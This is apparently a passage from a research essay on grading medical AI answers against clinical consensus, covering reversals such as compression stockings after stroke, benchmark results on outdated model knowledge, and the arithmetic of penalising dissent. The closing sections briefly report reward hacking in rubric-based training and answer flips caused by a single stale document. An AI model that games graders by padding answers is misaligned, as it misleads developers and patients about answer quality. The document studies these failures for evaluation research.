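A reversal can also be mistaken. One trial on the list compared a sleeping pill with a placebo in only 28 people, far too few to rule out a useful effect. Another tested yearly mammograms for women from age 40. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower with screening, but the confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so screening at that age is listed as a reversal. Since 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force has again recommended mammograms every two years from age 40.

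Other evidence suggests that counts of reversals miss many errors. *The reversal of cardiology practices* notes that only 11% of recommendations in American heart guidelines rested on the highest level of evidence, and 48% on the lowest. A practice that nobody has tested cannot appear in a count of reversals, however poor it is. The counts also exclude replacements, where a new practice beats the standard one, and Prasad and colleagues found 756 articles reporting these. Antibiotics for stomach ulcers would count as a replacement rather than a reversal, because the acid-reducing drugs used before them do heal ulcers.

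Nobody has measured how often consensus is wrong on the questions people ask a medical model. Many of those questions, such as when chest pain needs an ambulance, are unlike the ones that trials test. The 5% in the calculations below is an assumption.

### Compression stockings after a stroke

People who cannot move much after a stroke may develop blood clots in the legs, which can travel to the lungs. Thigh-length compression stockings were meant to prevent these clots by squeezing the legs. Doctors had used them since the 1930s, and their use spread after a trial published in 2000. National stroke guidelines recommended them, although Herrera-Perez and colleagues point out that there was little trial evidence in patients who had just had a stroke.

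The CLOTS 1 trial, published in 2009, randomly assigned about 2,500 such patients to usual care with or without stockings. Clots developed in 10.0% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adverse events affected 64 patients with stockings and 16 without, or about one extra patient harmed for every 26 given stockings.

If a model had advised against the stockings in 2008, a rater who followed the guidelines would have marked its answer as opposed to consensus. The same answer would have been correct a year later. The model's reasoning also matters. Noting the lack of trials in stroke patients would have been a good reason for doubt before anyone knew the result. But if the model had called all compression stockings useless, it would have reached the right advice by luck, because CLOTS 1 did not test them in other patients, such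 as those recovering from surgery.

### Facts Fade Fast: old and new answer keys

Reversals let evaluators score the same answers twice, against researchers' earlier conclusions and against their current ones. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) did this in *Facts Fade Fast*, using systematic reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, which gathers all the trials on a question and updates many of its reviews as new trials appear.

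They collected the abstracts of reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and labelled the review's conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review called for better trials, so its label is "not enough information". The 2019 review found a possible small benefit and is labelled "supported".

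The full set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Two annotators checked 100 of them and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct. The reviews for 1,535 research questions had more than one edition, and the verdict had changed for 512 of these questions. Those 512 form a second set, MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked every label in it.

A third of the updated questions therefore changed verdict, but most of these changes were probably not reversals.

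| Verdict | Old key | New key |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer. This settles an open question but doesn't necessarily overturn anything doctors believed.

Eight models then answered the 512 questions from memory. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights the three verdicts equally. The last column shows how often each model gave the outdated verdict.

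| Model | Old key | New key | Difference | Outdated verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |

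Six of the eight models scored higher under the old answer key. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, and suggest that older reviews have had more time to spread across the web and into the training text. Earlier reviews do appear more often than later ones in OLMo 2's open training data.

The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion because they are close to chance. A program that picked one of the three verdicts at random would score about 33 under either key and give the outdated verdict a third of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave the outdated verdict more often than that, but a bias toward one verdict could explain the excess. A program that always answered "not enough information" would be right on 46% of the questions under the old key and 31% under the new one, so it would look out of date even though it used no medical knowledge.

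Some questions also have no clear answer. A 2014 Cochrane review strongly supported giving probiotics to very premature babies to prevent a dangerous bowel disease. The 2023 edition called for more trials because the certainty of the evidence was low to moderate, and its label is "not enough information". Mistral answered that probiotics can reduce the risk and cited the 2014 review. The answer key marks this as outdated, although doubt about a benefit is different from evidence that there is none.

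Newer models do much better on clear reversals. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on 87 changes in medical advice, each with a dated official source. All 12 models scored at or near the maximum on changes made years before their training. On recent changes, GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 87%, though the questions about these changes may also have been harder.

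When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a single outdated document, it switched to a wrong answer on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without one. An automated grader given an old guideline as its standard may err just as easily.

These tests measure how well models keep up with a consensus that has already changed. None shows whether a model can recognise a mistaken consensus before a trial disproves it.

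### What a consensus score does with dissent

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the consensus is wrong on 50 of them. If a rater gives credit only for answers that agree with the consensus, a model that dissents loses credit even on those 50 questions.

| Model | Dissents | Correct dissents | Consensus score | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 94% | 97% |
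| C | 100 | 10 | 90% | 87% |

Model A always repeats the consensus, including its 50 errors, and gets full marks. Model B corrects 40 of those errors and introduces 20 new ones, so it is the most accurate of the three but scores 6 points less than A. Model C corrects 10 errors and introduces 90.

In general, if the consensus is wrong on *w* of *n* questions, and a model dissents on *d* of them and is correct in *c* of those dissents, then

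consensus score = 1 − *d*/*n*

share of answers that are right = 1 − *w*/*n* + (2*c* − *d*)/*n*

Every dissent from the consensus lowers the score by the same amount, whether or not it is correct. A correct dissent turns a wrong answer into a right one, and an incorrect dissent does the opposite, so accuracy rises only if more than half of the dissents are correct. Kaul and Khurshid write that agreement "has no strict relationship with the truth", and in this example the relationship depends on the share of dissents that are correct.

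The rule assumes that every question has one right answer, that the rater always knows what the consensus is, and that incorrect dissents occur only where the consensus is right. When questions have several possible answers, a model may also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy could then rise even if slightly fewer than half of the dissents were correct.

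It also treats all errors as equally serious. If an incorrect dissent does *h* times as much harm as a correct one does good, dissent is worthwhile only when the share of correct dissents is above

*h* ÷ (1 + *h*)

With *h* at 4, that is 80%. Model B, whose dissents are correct two-thirds of the time, would then do more harm than good. An *h* of 4 may be realistic for an app that people use at home without a physician, and a lower value may suit a tool for specialists.

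### The best case for the criterion, and where it fails

If consensus is wrong on only 5% of questions (50 in 1,000), most of a model's dissents will be correct only if it is more than 19 times as likely to dissent where the consensus is wrong as where it is right (950 ÷ 50 = 19). Model C is about twice as likely, so it has some ability to spot mistaken advice, but it would be right more often if it always repeated the consensus. Model B is 38 times as likely, so most of its dissents are correct.

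A weak model that disagrees with the consensus will therefore usually be wrong, and a rater who marks down every such disagreement will usually be right. For models like C, a higher consensus score generally means better medical answers.

This defence fails for a model like B, whose dissents are mostly correct. It is also weaker on disputed questions. Trials of established practice in the three general journals found the practice wrong 24% of the time. If the consensus on disputed questions were wrong that often, a model would need to be only about three times as likely to dissent where the consensus is wrong as where it is right for half of its dissents to be correct.

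The ranking of models can go wrong even earlier. Suppose one model dissents 60 times and is never correct, while another dissents 80 times and is correct in 35 of them. The first scores 94% for agreement but answers 89% of the questions correctly. The second scores 92% but answers 94% correctly, even though most of its dissents are mistakes.

A very high score also implies that a model has repeated some of the consensus's errors. On this test, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%. A model that scored 98% disagreed with the consensus only 20 times, so it must have repeated at least 30 of the consensus's 50 errors.

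### How often are models' departures justified?

No study seems to have established whether current models resemble B or C. The main evaluations do not count justified departures separately, including the one by Bergamaschi and colleagues, although it gives full marks to some alternatives. A few smaller studies provide limited evidence.

In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the records of 30 patients who had had cancer surgery, along with the relevant guidelines. The model's majority recommendation over three runs per case fully matched the German guideline in 21 cases. The recommendations of the hospital's tumour board, where specialists decide on treatment together, also fully matched it in 21.

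| | Board followed the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed from it | 4 | 5 |

In five of the nine cases where the model departed from the guideline, the specialists did too. This suggests that the guideline fitted many of the nine cases poorly, and Krollmann and colleagues interpret the overlap similarly. But the model and the specialists may have recommended different treatments, and the study did not follow the patients to see which treatment worked. Nine cases are also far too few to show whether more than half of the model's departures are justified.

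In a 2010 study by Stephen Persell and colleagues, doctors could record a medical reason for not prescribing a recommended heart drug, and reviewers found the reason appropriate 94% of the time, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. These were mostly exceptions for particular patients, not disagreements with the guideline. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* adds that the result might not hold where doctors have a financial incentive to record exceptions.

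The same thing is hard to measure for models, partly because experts disagree about which departures matter. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but showed only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful.

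Automated graders may also be stricter than specialists. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, an automated judge gave four cases the lowest mark for safety or factual consistency, partly because the advice did not follow the guideline closely enough. The rheumatologists scored the cases higher overall, since they also drew on experience and emerging evidence. An automated judge asked to decide which departures from guidelines are justified would probably accept too few.

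Experts may also disagree with advice that follows a guideline. For *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 recommendations a model made about breathing support. They found 95% consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 65%. In some cases, the model had left out important information or explained its advice incorrectly.

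To dissent well, a model also needs to know where the evidence is weak. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims, and their stated grades were no better than chance. The claims included 395 of the reversals collected by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, as examples of practices that once seemed well supported but turned out to be wrong. A simple statistical estimator recovered some information about the grade from the models' internal activity, but most of that information came from the wording of the claims. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

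The missing measurement is feasible. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of an AI adviser, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 encounters in which the system had raised a serious warning, judging whether the advice was safe and whether the clinician's decision was justified. A similar panel could review a model's departures from a guideline, preferably without knowing which answers came from a model.

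The reversal studies could supply a test that does not depend on expert opinion. An evaluator could give a model the evidence available before each trial in the 2013 study and ask it to predict whether the practice would hold up. Of these practices, 146 failed and 138 held up, so random guesses would be right about half the time, and a model would have to do clearly better than that. However, the results were probably in the training data of current models. Using trials that have not yet reported would avoid this problem, but the evaluator would have to wait for the results.

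### When the score becomes the reward

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question and an automated grader scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained four sizes of the Qwen3 model on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. A larger Qwen3 model did most of the grading. The same group of physicians wrote the criteria for both sets, so a higher test score would show that a model had learned what those physicians reward, but not whether the physicians were right.

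In the invented off-label case, the right answer scored 13% and the orthodox one 100%. If a model writes eight answers and only one recommends the off-label drug, the average score is 89%. Training then makes the off-label answer less likely because it scored 76 points below the average, even though it suits the patient best. After enough training, the model may hardly ever write it. Correcting the rubric might then have little effect, because a reward can only reinforce answers that the model still produces.

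Suppose that a developer trained models B and C from the earlier table on the consensus score until neither ever dissented.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 94% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| C | 90% | 100% | 87% | 95% |

Training would make the weak model much better and the strong one, B, slightly worse. Both scores would rise, so the developer would have no sign that B had got worse. The 40 correct dissents would also disappear, so researchers could not notice them and re-examine the advice.

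Real training is less extreme. Most HealthBench criteria concern something other than the choice of treatment, and some reward a model for admitting uncertainty. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models on general criteria that apply to many questions and got results competitive with training on rubrics people wrote for each question. General criteria are less likely to name a particular drug, so training on them may do less to discourage models from recommending unorthodox treatments.

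A model can also learn to satisfy the grader without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its medical training runs show the same patterns when scored on HealthBench as in its main experiments, but with smaller effects. About 76% of the HealthBench criteria in that analysis reward an answer for including something, so adding material can raise a model's score.

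If developers had based rewards on guidelines marked with their dates, as Mutisya and colleagues propose, they could have changed the criterion on stockings in 2009 and retrained the model. Until then, they would have been rewarding the model for recommending stockings. Before the trial, the reward could have favoured the right answer only if someone had given credit for pointing out that evidence in stroke patients was missing.
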